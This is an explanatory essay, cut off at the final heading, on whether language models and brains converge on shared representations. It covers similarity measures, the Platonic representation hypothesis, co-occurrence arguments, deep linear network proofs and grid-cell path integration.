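# Do brains and language models converge on the same representations, and what would that show about humanlike reasoning?

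## What it means for two systems to share a representation

Brains and artificial neural networks both turn their inputs into patterns of internal activity. Researchers have compared these patterns across AI models, and between AI models and brains, and have often found them similar. Several theories explain this similarity by proposing that systems that learn from the same world, or face the same task, should end up with the same internal representations.

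Maps of places are a convenient test case because both brains and language models seem to have them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of cities, lakes and buildings through Llama-2, Meta's family of language models, and estimated each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. Neuroscientists can estimate where a rat is in a room from the activity of cells in its brain, and people have the same kind of cells. Do the language model and the brain hold the same kind of map, and if so, does the model reason as a person does?

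The answer matters in practice because some proposals for safer AI rely on systems that reason as humans do. Language models seem like candidates because they are trained to imitate human writing. In imitation training, a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a human-written text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the token the human wrote more probable. Over a very large body of text, this brings the model's outputs close to those of people. Developers usually add other kinds of training afterwards. Imitation training does not directly constrain how the model arrives at its outputs, so anyone who wants to know whether it reasons like a person has to examine its internal workings as well as its outputs.

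### Representations, kernels and probes

A representation is the pattern of activity that a system assigns to an input, written as a list of numbers, or vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that takes an input and returns such a vector. In an artificial network, each number is the activation of one neuron, and researchers usually use the neurons of a single layer. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) likens a layer's activations to a snapshot of one brain region at one moment. In a brain, the numbers are typically the firing rates of recorded cells.

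Researchers compare representations in two systems by comparing the relations among items in each. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described the method to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". The vectors themselves can't be compared entry by entry, because one system may use 4,096 numbers and the other 300, and the twelfth neuron of the first need not correspond to the twelfth neuron of the second. Within each system, researchers take the inner product of the vectors for each pair of items by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. The table of inner products for all pairs is the system's kernel. It determines the representational geometry, meaning which items are close together and which are far apart. Two systems that process the same hundred items each have a kernel of a hundred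 rows and a hundred columns, however many neurons they have, so the kernels can be compared.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers fit to read one particular property off a system's representations. Gurnee and Tegmark recorded Llama-2's activity for 39,585 place names from around the world. They used some of the names to fit weights that turn the activity into a latitude and a longitude, then checked the predictions on names they had held back. When a linear probe succeeds, the information is present in the activity in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge.

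### Cognitive maps, place cells and grid cells

The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed the cognitive map in the 1940s to explain how rats find their way through mazes. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, defines it as a hypothetical internal representation of space that lets an animal navigate flexibly. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, use the term more broadly to include representations of a family tree or an ordering of people by age, provided that they support inferences beyond what the system has directly encountered. Recordings in small, simple rooms suggest that the brain's map of space preserves distances and directions, but Jeffery concludes from a wider range of data that the mammalian map is a mosaic of fragments at several scales, only some of which preserve distances accurately.

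Place cells were the first physical evidence for such a map. In 1971 John O'Keefe found cells in the rat's hippocampus that became active whenever the animal stood at a certain spot in a room, while other cells became active at other spots. He concluded that these cells form a map of the room (Nobel Assembly, 2014). He also suggested that an observer could fairly easily decode a rat's position from the cells' activity, according to the review *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*. Decoding position this way is the same operation as fitting a probe to a language model.

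Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, a region near the hippocampus, where May-Britt and Edvard Moser discovered them in 2005. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many spots, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain that the cells come in groups called modules, of which a rodent has only a handful. Within a module, the cells' lattices are shifted copies of one another. Most researchers link this arrangement to path integration, the ability to keep track of one's position by adding up one's movements.

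The human evidence comes mostly from people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Fine wires at the tips of their implanted electrodes can record single cells, as *Spatial Representations in the Human Brain* describes. *Grid-cell representations in mental simulation* reports that researchers recorded place cells in the hippocampus and grid cells in the entorhinal cortex while such patients explored virtual environments.

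### Scoring the agreement between two systems

The score that has dominated the recent debate is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Choose a set of n items and a small number k. For each item i, list its k nearest neighbours in system A and its k nearest neighbours in system B, and count how many items appear on both lists:

score(i) = |neighbours in A ∩ neighbours in B| / k

The score for the two systems is the average over all items. It runs from 0 (no shared neighbours for any item) to 1 (identical lists for every item).

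Suppose that the items are cities and we compare each city's two nearest neighbours (k = 2). In one system the nearest cities to Paris are Brussels and London, and in the other they are Brussels and Madrid. The systems share one of the two neighbours, so Paris scores 1/2. The overall score is the average over all the cities.

Whether 1/2 is a high score depends on how many cities are in the set. If the two systems are unrelated, each city on the first list has a k/(n−1) chance of being on the second, since B picks k neighbours out of n−1 candidates. The expected score is therefore also k/(n−1), as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With six cities and k = 2, the score expected by chance is 2/5, so the 1/2 for Paris is almost no evidence that the systems are related. The best-known comparison of language models with image models used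 k = 10 and n = 1,024, for which the score expected by chance is about 0.01.

The score ignores the order of the neighbours on a list. It also ignores their distances, a gap that *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) stresses, so two systems can match on which items are near each other but differ on how near they are. The score also depends on which items are included. Brussels may be a close neighbour of Paris among European capitals, but not in a set that includes every French town. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a sparse set, two systems can agree on an item's neighbours simply because nothing closer is available.

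Global similarity measures use the similarities between every pair of items. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It takes the two kernels, subtracts averages so that only differences between items count, multiplies the kernels entry by entry and adds up the products. A final division scales the result so that a kernel compared with itself gives 1. Suppose a system keeps the layout of each continent but moves the continents around, with Australia beside Europe and Africa on the far side of the world. As long as every city's two nearest neighbours are on its own continent, the neighbour score against a correct map stays at 1, but CKA falls because the similarities between cities on different continents have changed.

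Which measure is better depends on what one wants to know. Huh and colleagues preferred to compare neighbours because CKA is so strict, and they doubted that two systems need to agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. But a map has to get long distances right too, and a measure that ignores them can miss serious errors.

### Five levels of match

Two systems agree in decodable content when a probe can read the same property from both. They agree in geometry when the same items are close together or far apart in both. They share a neural code when their individual neurons respond in the same way, for instance in hexagonal lattices. They share a mechanism when the same steps lead from input to output. They agree in behaviour when they give the same answers. Agreement of one kind does not guarantee agreement of the next.

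Two systems can represent the same content without arranging it in the same geometry. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility against their own result. A model might hold only a separate yes-or-no signal for each country. A probe could then assign the signal for France the latitude of France and the signal for Japan the latitude of Japan, and would place every location at the centre of its country. The predictions would look like a world map because the probe had supplied the geography, but inside the model Lyon would be no closer to Geneva than to Tokyo. Something similar happens in practice with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that occur around it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted probes to such vectors for the same place names and accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in coordinates.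 The probes did much worse at ordering places within a country, as did the probes he fitted to language models.

Two systems can have the same geometry without having the same neural code. Suppose two neurons represent two items with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to only one item. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). Each neuron now responds to both items, but the inner products haven't changed, so the kernel, CKA and the neighbour score haven't either. Finding out whether a network contains grid cells therefore requires examining individual neurons, because comparing kernels cannot show it.

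The same neural code can also arise from different mechanisms. Dorrell and Whittington review models that start from simulated place cells and compress their activity into fewer neurons, none of which may have a negative firing rate. These neurons fire in hexagonal lattices. Yet the models do not perform path integration, because they involve no movement and no updating of position. The resemblance to the brain is also incomplete, since the lattices do not form modules of shifted copies as real grid cells do, a difference that checking only for hexagons would miss.

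Two systems can share a mechanism and still behave differently. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-by-four mazes written as text. One model learned to find shortest routes after reading a walk that visits all 16 squares exactly once. It was perfect at this but scored zero when the walk had any other length. The team then trained it further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps, and its accuracy on those rose above 97 percent. To compare the mechanisms before and after this training, they erased each version's internal record of the direction words ("NORTH", "EAST") at one layer after another. Both versions depended on those words through all twelve layers, and the team concluded that the core computation had stayed the same. The test covers only one aspect of that computation, so the mechanisms may differ in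 other ways.

Systems can also behave alike while representing things differently, and this matters more for language models because imitation training aims at behaviour. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which systems kept agreeing in function while their internal representations did not line up. Qin and colleagues told language models that Alice has a daughter Beth and that Beth has a daughter Carol, then asked about Alice and Carol. A system could build a whole family tree in advance and read off the positions, or it could store two separate links and join them when asked. Both methods would give the same answer. Qin and colleagues transplanted pieces of internal activity from one prompt into another, watched how the answers changed, and found that the models relied mainly on separate links.

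### Two reasons to expect a match

There are two kinds of argument for shared representations. One starts from the world that the data describe. Text and photographs record the same things, so systems that model either one well should arrange their representations of those things in similar ways. This idea underlies the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, whose senior author, Phillip Isola, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". The argument is about the geometry of representations and doesn't specify what individual neurons do.

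The other family starts from the task. If a problem has only one or very few good solutions under given constraints, any system that solves it under those constraints will reach a similar solution. The standard example is the explanation of grid cells by path integration. Here the prediction extends even to the neural code and the mechanism, but it applies only to systems that face the task.

Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, draw on both considerations. They expect two systems' representations to agree partially, to the extent that the systems' senses, goals and other constraints overlap.

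The two families make different predictions about the language model and the brain. Text about Paris and Brussels reflects where the cities lie, so there is some reason to expect a model that has processed enough of it to arrange them as a well-travelled person would, but no reason to expect hexagonal lattices. The task argument would give a reason to expect lattices, but only in a system that has to keep track of its own movements, and most text does not obviously demand this. Some text does, and when Baumgartner and colleagues trained another model only to continue random walks through the maze, a probe could read the coordinates of the squares off its middle layers. Readable coordinates are a match in content, but they fall well short of grid cells.

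Imitation training can also be seen as a task, that of predicting what people write. Whether it leads to humanlike reasoning then depends on how many different ways there are to predict this writing well.

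## The theory that learning from one world leads to one representation

Huh and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks differ in design, training objective and type of data. They call the end point the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks come to model the world that casts them. Huh and colleagues expect agreement between networks to grow as models get larger and learn from more data and more tasks.

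One forerunner of this idea is convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth. Another is the "Anna Karenina scenario" that Bansal and colleagues described in machine learning in 2021, in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. The name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. This scenario doesn't specify what the common representation is, and good networks might all share the same convenient shortcut. Huh and colleagues add that the common representation reflects the world behind the data, so they need separate arguments for why networks should agree and what they should agree on.

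### Three pressures towards agreement

Huh and colleagues first argue that every task a network must perform, and every example it must fit, rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for any ten of them. They count next-word prediction as many tasks at once. Cao and Yamins had already named the general idea that harder goals can be reached in fewer ways the "contravariance principle". They used it to explain why artificial networks that become good at a task such as recognising objects also come to resemble the parts of the brain that do the same job.

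The argument assumes more than a shrinking set of solutions, because even a small set can have very different members. Tasks also constrain a network's internal activity only indirectly, through its output. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) acknowledge that the original principle was informal and defined neither the difficulty of a task nor the size of the set of solutions, and they prove a precise version. In the simplest networks they study, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises linearly. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by the smallest number of neurons whose thresholds a network must use to solve it.

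Their proof relies on the kink at the threshold. Suppose a linear map (weighted sums plus a constant) converts network A's activity into network B's at two successive layers. A linear map can neither remove nor create a kink, so each kink that A uses must coincide with one in B. The neurons then match one to one, apart from a change of scale. A second theorem shows that if a linear map converts one network's last layer into the other's, and neither network has redundant neurons, then the earlier layers also match neuron by neuron, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

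Yamins and Nayebi assume but do not show that real networks and brains are free of redundancy, and that learning does not lead networks into the exceptional set. The first assumption is hard to meet for very large networks. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, the neuron-by-neuron result holds inside each layer's components but not in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

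Two networks whose neurons match perfectly can still differ in geometry. Suppose one network represents two items as the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1), which have an inner product of 5. If another network has the same neurons plus a copy of the second one, it represents those items as (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 1), with an inner product of 7. Yamins and Nayebi show that such copies can make the kernels (the tables of inner products between items) of two equivalent networks look arbitrarily different, unless researchers correct for them.

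Model capacity is the next pressure toward convergence. If one representation is the best possible for a given objective, small networks may be unable to implement it and so learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to implement it, so their representations should be more similar. This assumes that there is a single optimum, that it is nearly the same for different objectives, and that training finds it. Capacity alone could have the opposite effect, because a larger network can also implement more of the alternatives that fit the data equally well.

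Huh and colleagues rely on a bias towards simplicity to close this gap. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data even without an explicit penalty on complexity, and developers often add one, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. Huh and colleagues propose that the bias gets stronger as networks grow. This would produce agreement only if the simplest solution is unique and different network designs favour the same kind of simplicity. Neither condition is obviously met, since a function that is simple to build in one design may be awkward in another.

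All three pressures explain why agreement might increase. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the pressures don't explain why images and text should have any structure in common. Huh and colleagues address this question with a mathematical argument about an idealised world.

### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

The idealised world is a sequence of discrete events. An observation, such as a photograph or a word, is a one-to-one function of an event, so each event always produces the same observation and no two events produce the same one. A learner receives only the observations.

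Suppose a traveller moves among four towns, N, E, S and W, in that order around a loop road, and an event is the traveller's presence in one of them. If we pick two nearby moments at random, the probability that the traveller is in N at both is 0.12, and the same holds for each of the other towns. Each ordered pair of neighbouring towns, such as N then E, has a probability of 0.05, and each ordered pair of opposite towns, such as N then S, has a probability of 0.03. These sixteen probabilities add up to 1, and the traveller spends a quarter of the time in each town (0.12 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.25).

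A contrastive learner trains on pairs of observations. Positive pairs come from nearby moments, and negative pairs combine two observations drawn independently. The learner assigns a vector to each observation and uses the inner product of two vectors as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is positive. Suppose half of all pairs are positive. N followed by S makes up 0.03 of the positive pairs and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the negative ones. The odds that such a pair is positive are therefore 0.03/0.0625 = 0.48, and the best possible estimate of the log odds is ln 0.48 ≈ −0.734.

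This number is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of N and S:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The numerator is the probability that a and b occur together. The denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. PMI is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance and negative for pairs that do so less often.

| Pair | Probability together | Probability if unrelated | PMI |
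|---|---|---|---|
| A town and itself | 0.12 | 0.0625 | 0.652 |
| Neighbouring towns | 0.05 | 0.0625 | −0.223 |
| Opposite towns | 0.03 | 0.0625 | −0.734 |

If the share of positive pairs isn't one half, all the log odds shift by the same amount. The ideal learner's inner products therefore equal PMI plus a constant. Huh and colleagues derive essentially the same result for another common objective, in which the learner picks an observation's true partner from a set of candidates.

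It remains to show that vectors with these inner products exist. They don't exist for every table of numbers, since a vector's inner product with itself is a squared length and can't be negative. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist for some constant if the world is smooth enough. Roughly, different events must occur together at similar rates, none above chance, and each event must recur near itself often enough. The four towns fail this test, but the test is sufficient rather than necessary, and a constant of 0.132 makes the following vectors work:

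N = (0.83, 0, 0.30)
E = (0, 0.83, −0.30)
S = (−0.83, 0, 0.30)
W = (0, −0.83, −0.30)

The inner product of N and S, for example, is −0.69 + 0.09 = −0.60, which equals −0.734 + 0.132 to two decimal places. The first two dimensions account for most of the differences between the towns. Plotted on their own, they place the towns at the corners of a square, in their order along the road, so the learner has recovered a map of the loop only from how often towns appear together.

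Suppose a camera photographs the traveller's journey while a writer records it in words. If each town has exactly one photograph and one name, the photographs of N and S occur together exactly as often as the names of N and S. PMI depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for photographs and names. Two contrastive learners, one trained on the photographs and one on the names, will therefore end up with the same kernel, apart from a constant. This is Huh and colleagues' central result, and it holds for any number of media that meet the conditions.

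The theorem covers contrastive learners, whereas language models such as Llama-2 learn by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive learners also pick up co-occurrence, and they ran their own experiment with colours. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours from small photographs and computed the PMI of colours that lay within four pixels of each other. They also recorded how two language models, one trained contrastively and the other trained to fill in missing words, represented sentences containing 20 colour words. The team then arranged the colours in three dimensions by similarity, once for the pixel data and once for each model. All three arrangements roughly resembled CIELAB, a colour space in which equal numerical steps look like equal changes to the human eye. The result is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the experiment used few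 colour words and the team rotated, scaled and flipped each arrangement to fit CIELAB.

### What the idealised world leaves out

Real descriptions are rarely one-to-one. Suppose writers use a single name, "Northeast", for both N and E. The name now covers half the traveller's time. Two nearby moments both receive it with probability 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.34, so its PMI with itself is log(0.34/0.25) = 0.307. It occurs before S with probability 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, so its PMI with S is log(0.08/0.125) = −0.446. Its PMI with W is the same.

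The kernels of the two media no longer match. In the photographs, N is more similar to W than to S by 0.511 (−0.223 against −0.734), but in the text the difference is zero. Adding a constant can't remove this mismatch, because it would shift both values equally. The towns also no longer form a square in a text model, because N and E share one vector, leaving only three items to place. More text would not help, because the writers have discarded the information that distinguishes N from E.

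Huh and colleagues accept that their proof covers only one-to-one observations. They ask whether language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how an image could express a belief in freedom of speech. As a starting point for such cases, they propose that two models will converge if their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, the representations will align only up to a limit set by the information the inputs share and the capacity of each model. In the example, a photograph identifies one of four equally likely towns, which is 2 bits of information, while a name supplies 1.5 bits on average. Huh and colleagues give no formula for converting 1.5 bits into an expected alignment score. Their proposal has some support, since language models aligned better with image models when the captions were more detailed.

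Some tasks depend on information that different media don't share. For example, tone of voice can reverse the meaning of a sarcastic remark. Ramidi and Scharp cite experiments showing that when each medium carries its own essential information, training representations to agree more closely can worsen performance. In such cases, better models need not be more aligned.

The theorem also requires both learners to draw on the same distribution of experience, which one-to-one naming does not guarantee. Suppose every town has its own name again, but opposite towns are sporting rivals and reporters like to mention them together. In the newspapers, the probability of being mentioned together is now 0.05 for opposite towns and 0.04 for neighbouring towns. Their PMIs are −0.223 and −0.446, so the text kernel makes opposite towns more similar than neighbours. Its leading dimension puts N and S at one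 end and E and W at the other. The language model's map is therefore wrong about the road, even though the names lose no information and the map accurately reflects what reporters write about.

The assumption that events are discrete causes a subtler problem. To estimate how often two events occur together, a learner must recognise each one when it recurs. Hardly any two photographs or paragraphs are identical, so someone, or something in the learner, has to group them into kinds. In the colour experiment, Huh and colleagues did this themselves by sorting pixel colours into the cells of a grid. A different grouping would produce a different table of PMIs, so two networks that group their inputs differently could learn different representations even if they were trained on the same events.

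Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. They note that AI researchers often try to build systems that mimic human reasoning and tend to favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Some of the agreement among models, and between models and people, may therefore come from researchers' choices.

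### Convergence in deep linear networks

A contrastive objective applies directly to the inner products, so its optimum fixes the kernel. Many other objectives apply only to a network's outputs, and a network can produce the same outputs from very different internal activity. Suppose that a layer assigns the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to two inputs, so their inner product is 0. If the layer instead doubles the first entry of every vector and the next layer halves it, the outputs stay the same, but the vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their inner product becomes 3. Scaling by any other nonzero factor and then reversing it would also preserve the outputs, so infinitely many kernels are compatible with the same outputs.

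*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that training can nevertheless lead every network to the same kernel. It studies deep linear networks, whose layers compute weighted sums and have no thresholds. These networks are much less powerful than real ones, but their learning is complicated enough to be instructive. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the role of deep linear networks in the theory of deep learning to that of the harmonic oscillator in physics. It also includes common representations across models among the phenomena that such a theory should explain.

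In the proof, two networks receive the same inputs through different transformations, which stand for different media such as images and text. The transformations must be invertible, so they lose no information. The networks may differ in width and depth, and each sits between its own fixed outer layers. Both learn to produce the same targets, which include random noise. At the end of training, every layer of one network has the same kernel as every layer of the other, up to a scale factor.

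The cause is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. Earlier research had shown that SGD with steps of finite size approximately minimises the usual error plus a small multiple of the average squared gradient. The gradient measures how sharply the error on an example changes when the weights change. SGD therefore ends up at a solution with small gradients among those with the lowest error.

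Stretching a layer changes these gradients. If we multiply one entry of a layer's vectors by s and divide it by s again in the next layer, the squared gradient of the incoming weights is divided by s², and that of the outgoing weights is multiplied by s². If these start at 16 and 1, their sum becomes 16/s² + s², which is 17 without stretching and reaches its minimum, 8, only at s = 2. Ziyin and Chuang extend this reasoning to every way of stretching and mixing the entries, and find that the minimum fixes the layer's vectors up to a rotation, which leaves the kernel unchanged. The solution also does not depend on the outer layers or on how the inputs were transformed.

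None of the three pressures plays any part in this proof. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so Ziyin and Chuang regard them as equal in capacity and simplicity. The proof even conflicts with one of the proposed sources of simplicity, since adding weight decay breaks the perfect agreement. Ziyin and Chuang identify five other ways to break it:

- The training steps are infinitely small, in which case the result depends on the initial weights.
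- Training stops at a solution that does not have the lowest possible error.
- Each network's inputs contain features that the other's lack.
- The common solution is so steep that finite steps cannot settle there.
- The two networks learn differently transformed targets.

The theorem allows two models to have different inputs but requires them to have the same targets. A language model learns to predict words, while an image model may learn to predict category labels or missing patches of a picture, so the theorem doesn't cover the comparison between them that made the Platonic hypothesis famous. It does show that the training algorithm can produce agreement that the task alone would not.

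### Is the shared model a model of reality?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment alone can't show that models represent reality, even if all the idealisations held and every good model had the same kernel. Their reason is that alignment provides no criterion for what a representation is about. They draw on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Seeing a dog triggers a certain state in someone's brain, and seeing a horse in poor light triggers it too. We would like to say that the state represents a dog and that the person has mistaken the horse for one. But if a state is about whatever triggers it, then this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake.

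Comparing kernels doesn't help, because a kernel records only relations among a system's own responses. The four seasons form a loop, as the four towns do. If writers mentioned the seasons together at the same rates as the towns, the two kernels would be identical, and nobody could tell from the kernels alone which was about places and which about times of year.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at function instead. In the theories of Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea, the content of a state depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. Millikan ties this use to evolutionary history, but Shea says learning from success and failure can also establish it, so the states of an artificial network could have content. On this view, researchers who want to know what a language model's map is about must trace how later parts of the model use it.

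Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but deny that it is the fundamental structure of reality. They argue that Huh and colleagues conflate five claims: that representations share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it captures what is fundamental. Evidence that representations share a structure does not show that the structure is fundamental. The word "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in English models, and its Portuguese counterpart has equivalent neighbours, even though dragons do not exist. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe experience more than the world. The same lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to a hand that has been in hot water.

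Even words for real features may not match the world's fundamental categories. Ramidi and Scharp borrow an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined an object as "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Our own words might look as contrived as "grue" to someone who knew the fundamental categories. Agreement among systems that all learned from our words could not reveal this mismatch.

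These objections are weaker against the formal argument than against the Platonic language around it. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Someone writing about or drawing a dragon can then count as an event. The derivation still holds, but the "reality" that the models recover includes things that people made up.

Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure by human experience. Things people encounter together, such as mountains and trails, appear together in their writing and photographs. Recording equipment also reflects human needs. Ordinary cameras capture only the wavelengths our eyes can see, and image compression discards details we wouldn't notice. The colour experiment fits this account well, because it found agreement with CIELAB, which models human colour perception rather than the physics of light.

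A more modest reading, which Landau and Keren also set out, still stands. On this reading, different models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. If much of that structure comes from human experience, this reading gives more reason than the Platonic one to expect models to resemble people. But it predicts only a resemblance in geometry, because a table of co-occurrences contains no steps of reasoning. A person and a language model could both place the four towns at the corners of a square, but the person might use the square to plan a trip from N to S while the model only retrieved a sentence about the route.

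## The theory that tracking position requires a grid code

Co-occurrence can determine where the four towns lie relative to one another, but not what a traveller does with the map or how individual neurons encode it. The task-constraint explanation of grid cells addresses both. Its proponents start with a task, path integration, and work out which neural code performs it best when neurons are scarce and their firing rates are limited.

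Dorrell and Whittington list four facts that a complete theory should explain:

- Each grid cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice.
- Within a module, the lattices are shifted but not rotated copies of one another, and the shifts evenly cover all possible offsets.
- One animal has several modules, each with a different lattice.
- Each module has companion cells that fire only when the animal is at a lattice point and also heading in a particular direction. Neuroscientists call them conjunctive cells.

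### Evidence that grid cells serve path integration

The leading model of how a brain could perform path integration is the continuous attractor network. In the simplest version, which tracks heading, neurons form a ring ordered by the direction each one prefers, and their connections keep the activity in a single bump. Two more groups of neurons respond to heading combined with a turn, one group for left turns and the other for right. Each neuron in these groups receives input from one ring neuron and sends output to that neuron's neighbour in the direction of the turn. When the animal turns right, the right-turn neurons become more active and push the bump to the right. Biologists have since found such a circuit in the fruit fly.

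For position, the bump has to move in two dimensions, and a finite set of neurons has to cover a potentially unlimited area. Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed that the code repeats across space. They predicted neurons with lattice firing before anyone had discovered grid cells, although the lattices they proposed were square. In current versions of the model, conjunctive cells move the bump. A conjunctive cell tuned to east excites an ordinary grid cell whose lattice is shifted to the east.

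Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, looked for this wiring in rats. They inferred a connection wherever one cell consistently fired a few milliseconds before another. In 85 connected pairs, the grid cell's lattice was shifted from the conjunctive cell's by about a quarter of its spacing. On average, the shift pointed almost exactly in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction, though individual pairs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 degrees. This wiring fits the attractor model, but Vollan and colleagues propose a somewhat different use for it. About eight times a second, the position encoded by the grid cells sweeps about 20 centimetres out from the rat, alternately to the left and the right. They think the conjunctive cells steer these sweeps, which would let the animal sample its surroundings.

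Other experiments disrupt the entorhinal cortex. Lesions there impair path integration, and so does temporarily silencing the region in healthy mice, as *Path integration deficits are associated with phosphorylated tau accumulation* reports. But these methods affect every cell type in the region. Gil and colleagues (2018) used a more selective method, removing a receptor for the signalling chemical glutamate from the area. This disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration. Dorrell and Whittington report that the other spatial cells remained intact, which makes this the most precise evidence from experiments of this kind.

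In *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model*, Ying, Keinath and colleagues (2022) studied mice with a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease in people. By about five months, the mice's grid cells had become less regular, while their place cells and head-direction cells were still normal. The mice also did worse on a path-integration task. The link between the irregular grid cells and the worse performance is only a correlation, since the mutation also kills some neurons in the region and causes inflammation.

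Chen, Manson and colleagues (2016), in *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing*, found that complete darkness disrupts the grid cell lattices of mice, even when their sense of direction is largely preserved. If grid cells perform path integration, one might expect the opposite, with the lattices clearest when an animal has nothing else to rely on.

*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (Peng, Throm and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. Mice left a home base, searched in the dark for a lever in an unpredictable place, and then ran home for food. Maps of the grid cells' firing during the task showed no lattice and were almost unrelated to maps from free foraging (a correlation of 0.01, against 0.81 between two foraging sessions). Yet pairs of cells that fired together during foraging still did so in the dark, and a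 decoder could estimate the mouse's movements from the cells' activity. When the mouse reached the lever, the whole lattice shifted to line up with it. Because the lever's position changed between trials, averaging the maps over many trials blurred the pattern. The lattice's orientation also drifted during a search, and this drift predicted which direction the mouse took when it set off for home.

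These results support a role for grid cells in path integration, but they count against the idea that grid cells provide one fixed coordinate system. The most stable feature of the code is the relationship among the cells of a module.

### Why shifted copies make updating easy

A one-dimensional example shows why this relationship is useful. The positions along a corridor are numbered from 0 to 59, and three modules have 3, 4 and 5 cells. In the first module, cell 0 fires at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, cell 1 fires at 1, 4, 7 and so on, and cell 2 fires at the rest. The other modules repeat every 4 and every 5 positions. Exactly one cell per module is active at any position, and its number, or phase, is the remainder when we divide the position by the module's period. Position 17 has the phases (2, 1, 2).

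These 12 cells give each of the 60 positions a different label. Since no two of 3, 4 and 5 share a factor greater than 1, a combination of phases recurs only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps. Modules of 2, 4 and 6 cells would also use 12 in total, but their combinations would repeat after only 12 steps.

One step to the right adds 1 to each phase, and a phase that reaches its module's period returns to 0. So (2, 1, 2) becomes (0, 2, 3), the label of position 18. Each module can make this update without information from the others, and the rule is the same everywhere in the corridor. Each cell needs only one link, to the next cell in its module. Longer moves work the same way. Seven steps to the right add 1, 3 and 2 to the phases, which takes (2, 1, 2) to (0, 0, 4), or position 24.

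With place cells, updating is just as simple, but the corridor needs 60 cells with 60 links between them. A corridor twice as long would need twice as many.

A third option is an irregular code in which each cell fires at several scattered positions. This code can be very compact, since 12 cells that are either on or off have 4,096 possible combinations. But it is hard to update. If a cell fires at positions 4, 17 and 31, its activity alone doesn't determine which cells should fire after a step to the right, because positions 5, 18 and 32 have unrelated combinations. The system has to recognise the whole combination and store a separate rule for each of the 60 positions. It needs another set of rules for steps to the left, and none of them would help in a new corridor.

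The modular code is simple, but an error in one module can cause a large error in the estimated position. Position 5 has the phases (2, 1, 0), so only the third module distinguishes it from position 17. If that module is wrong by two phases, the estimated position jumps by 12. Adding more shifted copies to the first two modules wouldn't help, because all the cells in a module repeat at the same interval. In an irregular code, two positions that produce the same response in one cell will usually produce different responses in others.

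### Which assumption gives which fact

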